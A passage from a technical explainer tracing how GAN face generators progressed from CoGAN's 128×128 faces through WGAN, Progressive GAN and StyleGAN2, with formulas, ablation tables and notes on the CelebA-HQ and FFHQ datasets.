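Coupled GAN (CoGAN) generated 128×128 faces with convolutional layers similar to DCGAN's and several of the same training settings. It trained two generators together, one on faces with a feature such as eyeglasses and the other on faces without it. The generators shared weights in their first five layers, which set the broad content of the image, but not in the last two, which filled in details. Given the same random input, they therefore produced what looked like one person with and without glasses, even though the training set contained no matched pairs.

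Liu and Tuzel did not measure how realistic the faces were, but their tests on real photographs suggest that some real faces were outside the generator's range. They searched for a code that would reproduce a given photograph, then used the paired generator to change the feature. This worked when the generator could produce the original face, but gave blurry results when it couldn't.

### Techniques to steady the training

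Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, kept much of DCGAN's design and changed the training. One of their techniques, minibatch discrimination, targets mode collapse. An ordinary discriminator looks at one image at a time, so it cannot notice that all the images in a batch are the same. The new version also receives a measure of how close each image is to the others:

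$$o(x_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \exp\big(-\lVert M_i - M_j \rVert_1\big)$$

This simplified form uses a single measure of closeness, and M_i is a list of features computed from image i. In a batch of 64 identical images, every distance is 0 and each image gets a total of 63. If each pair is 5 units apart, the total is about 0.4. A batch of near-copies is now easy to detect, which pushes the generator to vary its output.

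The paper's other techniques deal mainly with instability:

- **Feature matching** trains the generator to match the average features of real images inside the discriminator, so that it doesn't just exploit the discriminator's current weaknesses.
- **Historical averaging** penalizes weights for moving far from their past average, which discourages circling.
- **One-sided label smoothing** gives real images a target of 0.9, say, instead of 1, to keep the discriminator from becoming overconfident.
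- **Virtual batch normalization** rescales values using a fixed reference batch. With the ordinary method, images in a small batch can influence each other. Goodfellow shows one batch that came out entirely orange-tinted and another that came out green.

When the team removed techniques one at a time, dropping minibatch discrimination hurt the CIFAR-10 results most, even more than dropping the class labels.

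The researchers also asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to separate generated CIFAR-10 images from real ones. The workers were wrong 21.3% of the time. The researchers were wrong less than 5% of the time, and workers improved when they received feedback on their mistakes, so much of the 21.3% may reflect inexperience or lack of effort. The figure also can't be compared directly with LAPGAN's 40%, which counts only the generated images that passed as real.

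Salimans and colleagues did not train on faces. Their most ambitious test used 128×128 ImageNet pictures from 1,000 classes. An unmodified DCGAN produced plausible colors and textures but no recognizable objects. With the new techniques, the model drew fur, eyes and noses, but did not combine them into anatomically correct animals.

### The best faces of late 2016

At the end of 2016, the largest faces in Goodfellow's row were CoGAN's, at 128×128 pixels. They were in color and had about seven times as many pixels as the pictures in the Toronto Face Database. A viewer could see a person's pose, hair color and expression, and whether they wore glasses.

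The clearest descriptions of early GAN errors concern subjects other than faces, since neither the DCGAN nor the CoGAN paper lists the typical faults of its faces. Goodfellow's tutorial shows generated ImageNet animals with the wrong number of body parts, objects that look too flat, and a cow that is both two-legged and four-legged. CelebA's faces are much more regular than ImageNet's animals, so gross errors of this kind were probably less common in generated faces. Limited variety was a more general problem. In October 2017, Karras and colleagues still described GAN images as sharp but fairly small and somewhat limited in variation, and training as unstable.

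## How did GAN faces reach a million pixels in 2017?

The best-known GAN faces went from 128×128 pixels in 2016 to 1024×1024, a little over a million pixels, in October 2017. Early that year, several teams replaced the original GAN loss with versions that made training steadier. Nvidia's Progressive GAN then combined one of these losses with a new training schedule that starts with tiny images and doubles their width and height at each stage.

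### The Wasserstein loss

In *Wasserstein GAN*, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) proposed minimizing the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of real and generated images, so that the generator's gradient would stay useful even against a very good discriminator. If the two distributions were piles of earth, this distance would be the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by how far it moves.

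"Wasserstein GAN" gives an example with two parallel lines, with the real data spread evenly along one and the generated data along the other. If the lines are 1 unit apart, the Wasserstein distance is 1, and if they are 0.1 apart, it is 0.1. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 in both cases and drops to 0 only when the lines coincide. A generator trained to minimize the Wasserstein distance therefore gets feedback as its output moves closer to the real data.

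Calculating the distance directly is impractical for images, so the method, WGAN, uses an equivalent formula:

$$W = \max_{\lVert f \rVert_L \le 1} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[f(G(z))]$$

The function f is a network called the critic, which replaces the discriminator. It gives each image a score that can be any number, rather than a probability. The condition under "max" limits the critic's slope, so the scores of two images can differ by at most 1 for each unit of distance between them. Without this limit, the critic could widen the gap between its scores for real and generated images indefinitely by scaling them up.

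WGAN imposed the limit by clipping every weight in the critic to between −0.01 and 0.01 after each update. Arjovsky and colleagues themselves called this a "clearly terrible way" to do it. A wide clipping range slows the critic's training, and a narrow one can make the gradients vanish.

The WGAN experiments used 64×64 images of bedrooms, not faces. With a standard DCGAN generator, the original GAN loss and the WGAN loss both gave good images. When the team removed batch normalization and used the same number of filters in every layer, the ordinary GAN failed to learn, but WGAN still produced bedrooms. The team saw no mode collapse in any WGAN experiment. WGAN's loss also fell as the images improved, so researchers could follow training without constantly inspecting samples.

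### WGAN-GP's gradient penalty

Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, kept the Wasserstein loss but dropped the clipping. They found that clipping pushed weights to the two ends of the allowed range and left the critic with functions that were too simple. In a 12-layer critic, the gradients grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer. Their version, WGAN-GP, adds a penalty to the critic's loss:

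$$10 \; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\big[(\lVert \nabla D(\hat{x}) \rVert - 1)^2\big]$$

Here x̂ is a random blend of a photograph and a generated image, and ‖∇D(x̂)‖ is the critic's slope at that point. A slope of 1 adds nothing to the loss, while a slope of 1.5 adds 10 × 0.5² = 2.5. The target is 1 because the best possible critic has that slope along the lines joining matching real and generated images.

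To test stability, the team trained 200 random variations of DCGAN's design on 32×32 ImageNet pictures, once with each loss. They counted how many passed various thresholds on the Inception Score, where higher is better. Their standard DCGAN scored 7.24.

| Inception Score above | Designs that passed with the standard loss | Designs that passed with WGAN-GP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 111 | 198 |
| 5 | 42 | 189 |
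| 7 | 6 | 109 |

With the same network, WGAN-GP produced images only about as good as those from the standard loss, but it let researchers train networks that had previously failed, including one with 101 layers. The largest images in the paper were of bedrooms, at 128×128 pixels.

### BEGAN's faces

In *BEGAN*, Berthelot, Schumm and Metz (2017) demonstrated their method mainly on faces. Their discriminator is an autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds images much as a VAE does. It learns to rebuild photographs accurately and generated images badly, while the generator learns to make images that the autoencoder rebuilds well.

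Since the discriminator usually wins too easily, BEGAN adjusts how hard it works against the generator. With L as the rebuilding error, the discriminator minimizes L(x) − kL(G(z)), and k changes after every step:

$$k_{t+1} = k_t + 0.001\,\big(\gamma L(x) - L(G(z))\big)$$

The setting γ is the target ratio between the two errors. If γ is 0.5 and the error on photographs is 0.10, the target for generated images is 0.05. If their error drops to 0.04, k rises slightly and the discriminator's training gives more weight to rejecting them. If their error is 0.06, k falls. Faces looked too similar at low values of γ and became more varied but more flawed as γ increased.

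The team trained on 360,000 celebrity photographs whose poses varied more than CelebA's. The generated 128×128 faces varied in expression, skin color and facial hair, and the team considered them anatomically coherent. None wore glasses, few looked old, and women outnumbered men. The team also trained models at up to 256×256, but larger images tended to lose sharpness.

BEGAN's showcase faces were no larger than CoGAN's from the year before. They may well have been better, but the team did not measure their realism. The team's only quality score was an Inception Score of 5.62 on CIFAR-10, lower than the 6.16 that Gulrajani and colleagues list for DCGAN.

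### How much the new losses helped

In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues compared the losses under similar conditions. They used the same network design throughout, except for BEGAN's autoencoder, and tried 100 combinations of settings for each method. They then retrained the best version of each 50 times from different random starting weights and averaged the FIDs, excluding outliers.

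| Method | FID on CelebA (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Original 2014 formula | 65.6 |
| Alternative generator loss from 2014 | 55.0 |
| WGAN | 41.3 |
| BEGAN | 38.9 |
| WGAN-GP | 30.0 |

WGAN-GP's FID was 45% lower than that of the better 2014 loss on faces, but three times as high on handwritten digits, at 20.3 against 6.8. Lucic and colleagues found no method that consistently beat that 2014 loss, and suggested that much of the reported progress might come from more computing power and tuning. Their results on CelebA faces do favor the newer losses, but none of the three papers that introduced them showed a convincing face larger than 128×128 pixels.

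### An earlier megapixel face

The first 1024×1024 GAN faces came from a commercial project. Marchesi trained a DCGAN for a campaign about how British media misrepresent new mothers, and described it in *Megapixel Size Image Creation using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017). He had about 1,800 pictures of women's faces from magazines and social media, but 70% of them were smaller than 512×512, so the network learned mostly from enlarged pictures.

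Marchesi had to cut the batch from 128 images at 192×192 pixels to 6 at full size because of memory limits. Larger images also made the generator more likely to diverge, so he stabilized training with an extra update every 50 steps. He also narrowed the range of the random inputs, which removed many visible faults, as truncation does.

Marchesi showed that a GAN could output a million pixels, but his paper includes only a couple of faces at full size and no measure of their quality. It therefore did not show that a GAN could produce convincing detail in many different faces at that size. Karras and colleagues acknowledged the work but described their own results as far more varied and of higher quality.

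### Growing the networks

Progressive GAN avoids learning everything at full size by starting with images so small that they show little more than patches of color. Training works like this:

1. Shrink the photographs to 4×4 pixels and train a small generator and discriminator on them. This stage uses 800,000 photographs, counting repeats.
2. Add layers to both networks for 8×8 images.
3. Fade the new layers in over the next 800,000 photographs.
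4. Train at the new size for another 800,000.
5. Repeat for each doubling up to 1024×1024, eight in all.

New layers start with random weights, so adding them at full strength would disrupt what the smaller networks had learned. During the fade, the generator's output is a mixture:

$$\text{image} = (1 - \alpha)\,u(\text{old output}) + \alpha\,(\text{new output})$$

Here u doubles the old image's size by repeating each pixel, and the weight α rises steadily from 0 to 1. At first the result is the enlarged old image. Halfway through, if a pixel is 0.2 in the old output and 0.6 in the new one, the mixture gives 0.4. The discriminator's new layers fade in similarly, and the photographs go through the same blend of two resolutions so the comparison stays fair.

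Karras and colleagues reasoned that each stage is much simpler than the full task. The network first learns the broad layout of a face, and each new set of layers has to add only finer detail. The theory of thin sheets supports this reasoning. A 4×4 color image has 48 numbers, fewer than the 512 in Progressive GAN's latent code, so the code does not confine the generator's output to a thin sheet at this size, as it does at 1024×1024.

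LAPGAN had also built images from coarse to fine, but it used a separate GAN for each size. Progressive GAN used one generator and one discriminator, and all their layers continued to train as the networks grew. By the end, the discriminator was trained on whole 1024×1024 faces, both generated and real.

### Three repairs for small batches

The team cut the batch from 16 images at sizes up to 128×128 to 3 at full size to stay within the available memory. Keeping training stable with so few images required other changes besides growing the networks.

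**Minibatch standard deviation** prevents the generator from producing too little variety. The discriminator calculates how much each feature varies across the batch at each position, then averages the results into one number. If all the images in a batch are identical, the number is 0, so the discriminator can easily distinguish them from a batch of different photographs. Minibatch discrimination, from 2016, had the same purpose but required the network to learn many extra weights, while the new version adds none.

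**Equalized learning rate** prevents some weights from being trained much more slowly than others. The usual training algorithms move every weight by a similar amount, whatever its scale. If each step is 0.001, a weight that needs to change by 0.01 takes 10 steps, while one that needs to change by 1 takes 1,000. Progressive GAN therefore starts all weights on the same scale and multiplies each layer's weights by a fixed constant whenever the network runs.

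**Pixelwise normalization** prevents the numbers inside the generator from growing out of control. The team noticed that mode collapse often happened within about a dozen batches. It usually began when the discriminator overshot and sent back exaggerated gradients, after which the signals in both networks escalated. After each main convolutional layer, the generator now rescales the features a₁ to a_N at every pixel:

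$$b_j = \frac{a_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i^2}}$$

With two features, (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become about (0.85, 1.13). Normalization keeps the ratio between the features but fixes their overall size, so the values can't escalate. The full formula also includes a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.

### Sliced Wasserstein distance

To find out how much each change helped, the team needed a score that reflected both image quality and variety. An existing measure, MS-SSIM, compares generated images only with one another. Its scores for the team's starting model, WGAN-GP, and final model were almost the same, even though the final model was clearly better.

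The researchers instead compared small patches of real and generated images, using sliced Wasserstein distance:

1. Generate 16,384 images and take the same number of photographs.
2. Split each image into levels of detail. The coarsest is a 16×16 version of the image, and each finer level holds the detail that the level before leaves out.
3. Take 128 random patches of 7×7 pixels from each level of each image, which gives about 2.1 million patches per level. Each patch is a list of 147 numbers, three colors for each of 49 pixels.
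4. Adjust the colors to a common average and spread.
5. Project the patches onto a random direction, which turns each list into a single number. Measure the Wasserstein distance between the real and generated numbers.
6. Repeat for 512 directions and average the results.

The projections make the calculation fast, because the Wasserstein distance between two equally long lists of single numbers is just the average difference between them once both are sorted. If the real patches give 1, 3 and 5 and the generated ones give 2, 3 and 7, the differences are 1, 0 and 2, so the distance is 1.

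A low distance at the 16×16 level means the broad structure is similar, and a low distance at the finest level means edges and noise are similar. Unlike FID, the method does not use a classifier trained on ImageNet. Its weakness is that a 7×7 patch of fine detail covers only a tiny part of a face, too little to show whether the two eyes match.

### What each change contributed

The team ran its main comparison on CelebA at 128×128 pixels, starting from WGAN-GP and making one change after another. To make the differences clearer, it used a smaller network than usual and stopped training after 10 million photographs in every run but the last. The last run used the full network and trained for longer.

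| Change, added to all those above | Average sliced Wasserstein distance, × 1,000 |
|---|---|
| WGAN-GP baseline, with batches of 64 | 9.28 |
| Progressive growing | 4.28 |
| Batches cut to 16 | 46.23 |
| New training settings, batch and layer normalization removed | 8.07 |
| Minibatch standard deviation | 7.04 |
| Equalized learning rate | 4.39 |
| Pixelwise normalization | 3.56 |
| Full network, trained to convergence | 2.96 |

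Progressive growing alone cut the distance by 54%. Reducing the batch size then made the distance almost 11 times larger, and the faces looked unnatural. The largest recovery came from new training settings and the removal of the old normalization layers, changes that are among the least noticed in the paper. The three named repairs then cut the distance from 8.07 to 3.56. Minibatch discrimination, tested in place of the new standard-deviation layer, raised it from 8.07 to 9.84.

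With batches of 64, growing accounts for most of the improvement on faces. The full set of changes gave a distance only 17% lower than growing alone. But batches of 64 would not fit in memory at 1024×1024, and growing did not prevent the effects of small batches. The megapixel result therefore depended on the other changes as well as on growing. Those changes mattered more for bedrooms, where they reduced the distance from 7.60 with growing alone to 4.01.

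Every row of the table after the first includes progressive growing, so none tests the repairs without it. In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) came close to such a test. They trained a GAN on CelebA-HQ at the full 1024×1024 from the start, without growing but also without the other techniques that Progressive GAN used for stability.

Their main tool was a simpler gradient penalty, now known as R1, which applies only to photographs:

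$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\lVert \nabla D(x) \rVert^2\big]$$

Here γ sets the strength of the penalty. Once the generator matches the photographs, any remaining slope in the discriminator would push the generator away again, and R1 flattens that slope. In a simple game with one weight per network, R1 provably makes the two networks settle at the balance point if the training steps are small enough. With WGAN and WGAN-GP, the networks did not settle in the same game, although WGAN-GP often worked well in practice.

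Mescheder and colleagues showed that stable training at a million pixels did not require growing. They published random samples of their faces but no score to compare with Progressive GAN's, so their work doesn't settle whether growing gave better faces. Later work also moved toward fewer special techniques. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) presents a GAN with a more stable loss that made several of the old tricks unnecessary.

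### Making CelebA-HQ

A generator cannot learn million-pixel detail from small photographs, and the public datasets in common use for GANs went up to only about 480×480. The original files behind CelebA ranged from 43×55 pixels to 6732×8984, and some showed whole crowds. Karras and colleagues processed all of them:

1. One neural network removed the marks left by JPEG compression.
2. Another enlarged the image four times and filled in plausible detail.
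3. Where a face was too near the edge, the program extended the picture with a blurred mirror image.
4. It used the labeled positions of the eyes and mouth to rotate and crop the picture. The crop was at least four times as wide as the distance between the eyes.
5. It resized the result to 1024×1024.
6. It ranked the images by the range of fine and coarse detail they contained, which penalized blurry ones, and kept the best 30,000.

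CelebA-HQ thus contains about 15% of the original pictures, all aligned. This made the task easier, because the generator did not have to learn faces in arbitrary positions or copy the flaws of bad photographs. The enlarging network was also trained adversarially, like a GAN, and it generated some of the pictures' fine detail before Progressive GAN trained on them. A perfect match with CelebA-HQ would therefore not quite be a perfect match with untouched photographs.

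### Cost and results

Progressive GAN's final model trained for four days on eight Nvidia V100 graphics processors, or 32 processor-days. BEGAN's largest 128×128 model had taken 10 processor-days on the older P100. The increase in computing was modest compared with the 64-fold increase in pixels per face.

Growing saved time because much of the training used small images and shallow networks. In a test on one P100, training up to 1024×1024 processed 6.4 million photographs in 96 hours. The team estimated that a network at full size throughout would need about 520 hours, 5.4 times as long. That comparison counts a 4×4 photograph the same as a 1024×1024 one, so it measures how fast the network processes photographs, not how soon its faces reach a given quality. The team reported that growing reached comparable quality up to two to six times faster, depending on the resolution.

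The choice of loss mattered less than it had seemed to in the spring. Progressive GAN normally used WGAN-GP, but the team also produced 1024×1024 faces with a least-squares loss. That version was less stable, needed added noise in the discriminator, and tended to lose variety in long runs.

The team selected the main 1024×1024 faces shown in the paper, but also published a larger set. It printed the most similar training photographs below some of the generated faces so that readers could check for copying. It did not test whether people could tell the generated faces from photographs.

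Karras and colleagues wrote that there was "a long way to true photorealism", because their models still bent objects that should be straight and got some of the finest detail wrong. But for faces, they thought convincing realism "may now be within reach" on CelebA-HQ.

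## What did StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 change?

StyleGAN, which Nvidia researchers posted in December 2018, kept Progressive GAN's discriminator and growing schedule but rebuilt the generator. StyleGAN2 followed in December 2019 and fixed visible faults in StyleGAN's portraits, such as round blotches and teeth that didn't turn with the head. Both models produced 1024×1024 images, the size Progressive GAN had reached in 2017, but FID on FFHQ fell from 8.04 for Progressive GAN to 4.40 for StyleGAN and 2.84 for StyleGAN2.

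### The mapping network

In an ordinary GAN, the latent code enters at the generator's first layer and reaches later layers only through the ones before them. Karras and colleagues added a mapping network, eight fully connected layers that turn the latent code z, a list of 512 numbers, into a new list of 512 numbers, w. The code w then directly affects every layer of the generator.

The conversion helps because researchers fix the distribution of z in advance, regardless of the training photographs. Suppose one number in z controlled how masculine a face looks and another controlled hair length. Random codes would then often combine a very masculine face with very long hair. If the photographs included no long-haired men, the discriminator would reject those faces, and the generator would have to change how codes correspond to features until it stopped producing them. Changing one number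 in z could then change several features at once.

Because w does not have to follow a fixed distribution, the mapping network can do much of the bending between the random input and facial features. Moving in a straight line through the space of w then comes closer to changing only one feature.

### A constant input and adaptive normalization

The rest of the generator starts from a constant 4×4 grid with 512 values at each position. Training sets these values, which then stay the same for every face. At first the team also fed the latent code into the first layer, as in older GANs, but they stopped after finding that it no longer helped.

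All the differences between faces therefore enter later, through 18 layers, two for each image size from 4×4 to 1024×1024. Each layer produces a set of feature maps, which are grids showing how strongly a given pattern appears at each position. An operation called adaptive instance normalization, or AdaIN, then adjusts each map:

$$\text{AdaIN}(x_i, y) = y_{s,i}\,\frac{x_i - \mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)} + y_{b,i}$$

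Here x_i is one feature map, and μ(x_i) and σ(x_i) are its average and standard deviation. A small learned calculation produces the scale y_s,i and the offset y_b,i from w. Together, the scales and offsets for a layer are its "style". The team took the word from style transfer, a technique for redrawing one picture in the manner of another.

Suppose half the values in a map are 2 and half are 6. The average is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, so normalization turns the values into −1 and 1. A scale of 3 and an offset of 5 then give 2 and 8. Starting values of 200 and 600 would give the same result. Each style controls only one layer's features, because the next AdaIN operation replaces their averages and spreads. But the original strength of each map is also lost, which later turned out to matter.

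### Noise and style mixing

Portraits contain many details that are effectively random, such as the exact position of each hair, freckle and pore. An ordinary generator has to produce this randomness from its latent code, which takes up capacity and often leaves repeating patterns. StyleGAN instead adds a new grid of random numbers after every convolution, scaled by a learned amount for each feature map.

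Karras and colleagues generated the same faces 100 times with different noise. The hair, outlines, eye reflections and parts of the background changed, but identity and pose stayed the same. Without noise, the faces looked like paintings. Noise in the layers from 64×64 upward added fine curls and skin pores, while noise in the lower-resolution layers produced large curls and larger background shapes.

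Because w acts on each layer separately, one face can also supply the styles for some layers and a second face the styles for the rest. This is style mixing. When the team copied styles from one face to another, the effect depended on the layers:

- **4×4 to 8×8:** pose, face shape, general hairstyle and glasses.
- **16×16 to 32×32:** smaller facial features, details of the hairstyle, and whether the eyes are open.
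- **64×64 to 1024×1024:** mainly colors and fine texture.

The final model used two codes for 90% of the images it generated during training, switching from one to the other at a random layer. This kept the generator from depending on neighboring layers having related styles. FID hardly changed for ordinary faces, going from 4.42 to 4.40, but for faces mixed from two codes it improved from 8.22 to 5.11. The technique therefore mainly gave users more control and did little for the realism of ordinary portraits.

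### Making FFHQ

Nvidia's *ffhq dataset*, the official page for FFHQ, describes how the StyleGAN team put the portraits together:

1. Collect photographs from Flickr whose licenses allow free use, adaptation and redistribution for noncommercial purposes.
2. Find the faces, mark 68 points on each one, and use them to rotate and crop the picture to 1024×1024.
3. Remove unsuitable pictures with automatic filters.
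4. Pay Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to remove the remaining statues, paintings and photographs of photographs.

The description of FFHQ mentions no neural network for adding detail, whereas the process for CelebA-HQ used one, so FFHQ is probably a better record of what a camera captures at this size. The team trained StyleGAN on all 70,000 portraits and their mirror images, and held none back for testing.

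Harvey (2023), in *FFHQ Dataset*, counted 67,646 original photographs from 14,522 Flickr accounts. Some group photographs supplied more than one face. He criticized Nvidia for using the photographs without explicit consent from the photographers or the people shown. By August 2023, the owners had deleted or hidden 7,734 of them on Flickr, but copies remained in the dataset, though Nvidia offers to remove pictures on request.

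Harvey reproduces age labels from a later dataset that put about 18% of FFHQ's faces under 18 and half between 18 and 36. FFHQ also inherited the biases of Flickr. For *Capturing variability in children's faces* (2025), researchers generated 50,000 StyleGAN2 faces to find realistic pictures of children, and had to correct for the model's tendency to produce White faces. A model can therefore produce convincing individual portraits without representing people evenly.

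### Where StyleGAN's gain came from

Karras and colleagues started from Progressive GAN and made one set of changes after another. They scored each version on both face datasets:

| Version, with each change added to those above | FID on CelebA-HQ | FID on FFHQ |
|---|---|---|
| A. Progressive GAN | 7.79 | 8.04 |
| B. Tuning and other training changes | 6.11 | 5.25 |
| C. Mapping network and styles | 5.34 | 4.85 |
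| D. Constant input | 5.07 | 4.88 |
| E. Noise | 5.06 | 4.42 |
| F. Training with mixed styles | 5.17 | 4.40 |

Step B accounted for 2.79 points of the 3.64-point improvement in FID on FFHQ, or about three quarters, before the team had added any of StyleGAN's new parts. In this step, the team gave both networks a smoother way of enlarging and shrinking their feature maps, and started growing the networks at 8×8 instead of 4×4. On FFHQ, the team also replaced the WGAN-GP loss with Goodfellow's alternative loss from 2014 and the R1 penalty. FID kept improving for longer with R1, so the team extended training from 12 million photographs, counting repeats, to 25 million.

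The paper does not test these changes separately, so it's unclear how much each one helped. The new loss cannot explain all of the improvement, because the CelebA-HQ models kept the WGAN-GP loss and step B still supplied 64% of the gain there. StyleGAN is named and known for its new generator, but steps C to F lowered FID on FFHQ by only 16%, from 5.25 to 4.40.

Even that smaller gain did not depend entirely on styles. Putting the mapping network in front of the older kind of generator lowered FID from 5.25 to 4.87, almost as far as the 4.85 reached with styles as well. The style-based generator without a mapping network scored 5.06. A difference like that between 4.42 and 4.40 is too small to interpret, given how much FID varies by chance during training.

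The paper did not test whether people found the faces more realistic at each step. Nierula, Melnik and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond FID*, provide some indirect evidence. They showed 20 people 720 photographs and 720 generated faces for about a third of a second each. The generated faces came from successive training snapshots of one GAN, with FIDs from 20.84 down to 4.68. People generally accepted more faces as real when FID was lower, but badly drawn glasses could make a face look fake even when FID was low. StyleGAN's faces therefore probably became more convincing as FID fell from 8.04 to 5.25, although the experiment used a different generator and smaller images.

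### Droplets and weight demodulation

Many StyleGAN portraits contained a shiny blob that looked like a drop of water, often where the hair met the background. Karras and colleagues found that these blobs were far more common inside the generator than in the finished images. They began to form at around 64×64 resolution, appeared in every feature map from then on, and grew stronger at higher resolutions. This was puzzling, because a discriminator should easily learn to reject such a consistent flaw.

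The team traced the problem to AdaIN, which normalizes each feature map separately and so removes information about the maps' relative strengths. The generator may need that information, and it can get around the normalization by producing a very bright spot. For example, a 64×64 map whose values are half 1 and half −1 has a standard deviation of 1. If one pixel rises to 640, the standard deviation becomes about 10, and normalization shrinks all the other values to about a tenth of what they were. The generator can therefore control the strength of the rest of the map by changing how bright the spot is.

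Two observations support this explanation. The droplets disappeared when the team removed the normalization step. In the roughly 0.1% of images where no droplet formed, the face was badly corrupted, which suggests that the generator depended on the droplet.

Tan, Wen and Yang (2021), in *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN*, proposed a less purposeful origin. In their account, random noise creates a few unusually strong pixels, and normalization then amplifies them. If a strong region covers a share α of a map and the rest is close to zero, its average value after normalization is about:

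$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}$$

A facial feature that covers a tenth of the map gets a value of 3, while a 4-pixel spot in a 32×32 map gets about 16. This explains why small spots become so strong. The researchers also found that changing only the noise moved the droplet and left the face almost unchanged.

But noise can't be the whole cause, because Tan and colleagues also found droplets in a StyleGAN they had trained without noise. Their calculation explains how a spot grows, and the corrupted faces suggest that the generator had come to depend on the spot, but both accounts attribute the droplets to the normalization.

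Simply removing AdaIN's normalization would have made style mixing unreliable, because one style can make a feature map ten times stronger or more, and later layers would then receive values far outside their usual range. StyleGAN2 instead adjusts the weights of the convolution itself. It first multiplies them by the style's scales, then divides them by the spread that the output should have:

$$w'_{ijk} = s_i\, w_{ijk}, \qquad w''_{ijk} = \frac{w'_{ijk}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,k} (w'_{ijk})^2 + \epsilon}}$$

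In this formula, w stands for the convolution's weights, not the latent code. s_i is the scale for incoming feature map i, j labels the outgoing map, and k labels the position within the filter. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The second operation is called weight demodulation.

Suppose an outgoing map combines two incoming maps with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, and the style scales them by 10 and 1. The weights become 6 and 0.8. Dividing both by √(6² + 0.8²), or about 6.05, gives 0.99 and 0.13. The style still makes the first map dominate, but the output keeps a spread of about 1.

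This calculation assumes each incoming map has a typical spread instead of measuring its actual values. A bright spot therefore no longer weakens the rest of the map, so making one no longer helps the generator. This removed the droplets, which had affected nearly every image, but FID on FFHQ only changed from 4.40 to 4.39, so the score had barely reflected the fault.

### Teeth that stayed in place

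Another fault was easiest to see in videos that morphed one generated face into another. As the head turned, the teeth sometimes stayed lined up with the camera instead of following the mouth. The eyes could also stay in one place and then jump to another.

Karras and colleagues blamed progressive growing for tying features such as teeth to particular positions on the grid. During training, each resolution from 8×8 upward temporarily serves as the final output, so its layers have to produce the sharpest detail possible at that size. They believed this left too much fine detail in the intermediate layers. In their images, the feature maps from the progressively grown network contained much more fine detail, which fits this explanation.

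StyleGAN2 therefore trains all its layers from the start. Its generator produces a color image at every size, enlarges the smaller ones, and adds them all up. This resembles LAPGAN's pyramid, but StyleGAN2 has a single discriminator, which receives only the finished image. The discriminator uses residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, so each block only has to learn the change to make to its input.

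StyleGAN2's generator still learned broad shapes first. Early in training, its low-resolution layers contributed most of the image, and the finer layers gradually contributed more. This order emerged without progressive growing, which had imposed it by adding layers on a schedule.

### Sharpened 512×512 pictures

The new design also let the team measure how much each resolution contributed to a face, based on how much the pixel values at each size varied across 1,024 random images. The 1024×1024 layers contributed little even at the end of training, when the team had expected them to dominate. Looking more closely, they found that the images lacked some of the pixel-level detail in the photographs and resembled sharpened 512×512 pictures.

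Earlier claims about megapixel faces need some caution, because an image file can have a million pixels without a million pixels' worth of detail. The StyleGAN2 paper measured this in an early version of StyleGAN2 but does not report the same measurement for StyleGAN or Progressive GAN.

The researchers suspected the networks were too small, so they doubled the number of feature maps in the layers from 64×64 to 1024×1024. The generator grew from 25 million to 30 million weights, and the discriminator from 24 million to 29 million. The highest-resolution layers then contributed much more to the image, and FID improved from 3.31 to 2.84.

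### Perceptual path length

StyleGAN2's other main change came from a measure that the StyleGAN paper had introduced for a different purpose. Perceptual path length shows how smoothly the image changes as the latent code moves from one face to another. In a poorly organized latent space, a path between two people without glasses might pass through someone with glasses. To calculate the length:

1. Pick two random codes, w₁ and w₂, and a random point on the straight line between them.
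2. Generate one image at that point and another a tiny step further along, with a step size ε of 0.0001.
3. Measure how different the images look, using a distance d based on the VGG-16 classifier and adjusted to match human judgments of similarity.
4. Divide by ε² and average over 100,000 pairs.

As a formula, with g for the generator and t for the position along the line:

$$\ell_W = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\, d\big(g(w_t),\, g(w_{t+\epsilon})\big)\right], \qquad w_t = (1-t)\,w_1 + t\,w_2$$

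The distance d is divided by ε² because, for small steps, d grows with the square of the step size. If a step changes the image by a distance of 0.000002, the score is 0.000002 / 0.00000001 = 200. Lower scores mean smoother changes. In the StyleGAN paper's FFHQ tests, which measured steps at the ends of each path, the older type of generator scored 415 and the finished StyleGAN scored 196.

The StyleGAN2 paper calculated perceptual path length, a measure of smoothness, for individual pictures of cats. Pictures with low values usually looked like proper cats, while those with high values were often malformed. The paper suggested that during training, the generator enlarges the region of latent space that gives good images and squeezes the bad ones into small regions, where the image changes rapidly. It did not prove this, but the idea would explain why a measure of smoothness also reflects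 quality.

A generator could get a perfect path length by producing the same face from every code, so minimizing the length directly would destroy variety. StyleGAN2 instead encourages the image to change at an even rate throughout the latent space. It adds this penalty, called path length regularization, to the generator's loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w,\,y}\big(\lVert J_w^{T}\, y \rVert - a\big)^2$$

The matrix J_w records how each pixel changes when each number in the latent code w changes slightly, and y is an image of random noise. The length ‖J_wᵀy‖ measures how sensitive the image is to w, in a randomly chosen direction. The target a is a running average of this length over earlier training steps. If the average is 2, a length of 3 gives a penalty of (3 − 2)² = 1, and a length of 2 gives no penalty. The penalty is lowest when steps of equal size anywhere in w change the image by equal amounts.

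The smoother generator also made it easier to work backward from a picture to its latent code. The team could recreate StyleGAN2's own images almost perfectly, which helps to identify where a fake came from. Reconstructions of real training photographs differed clearly from the originals, so even StyleGAN2 could not reproduce many of the faces in its training data.

### What lowered StyleGAN2's FID

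The StyleGAN2 paper reports how the scores on FFHQ changed with each addition. Its path lengths are a little higher than those in the StyleGAN paper because it measures the whole image instead of a crop around the face.

| Version, with each change added to those above | FID | Path length | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 4.40 | 212.1 | 0.721 | 0.399 |
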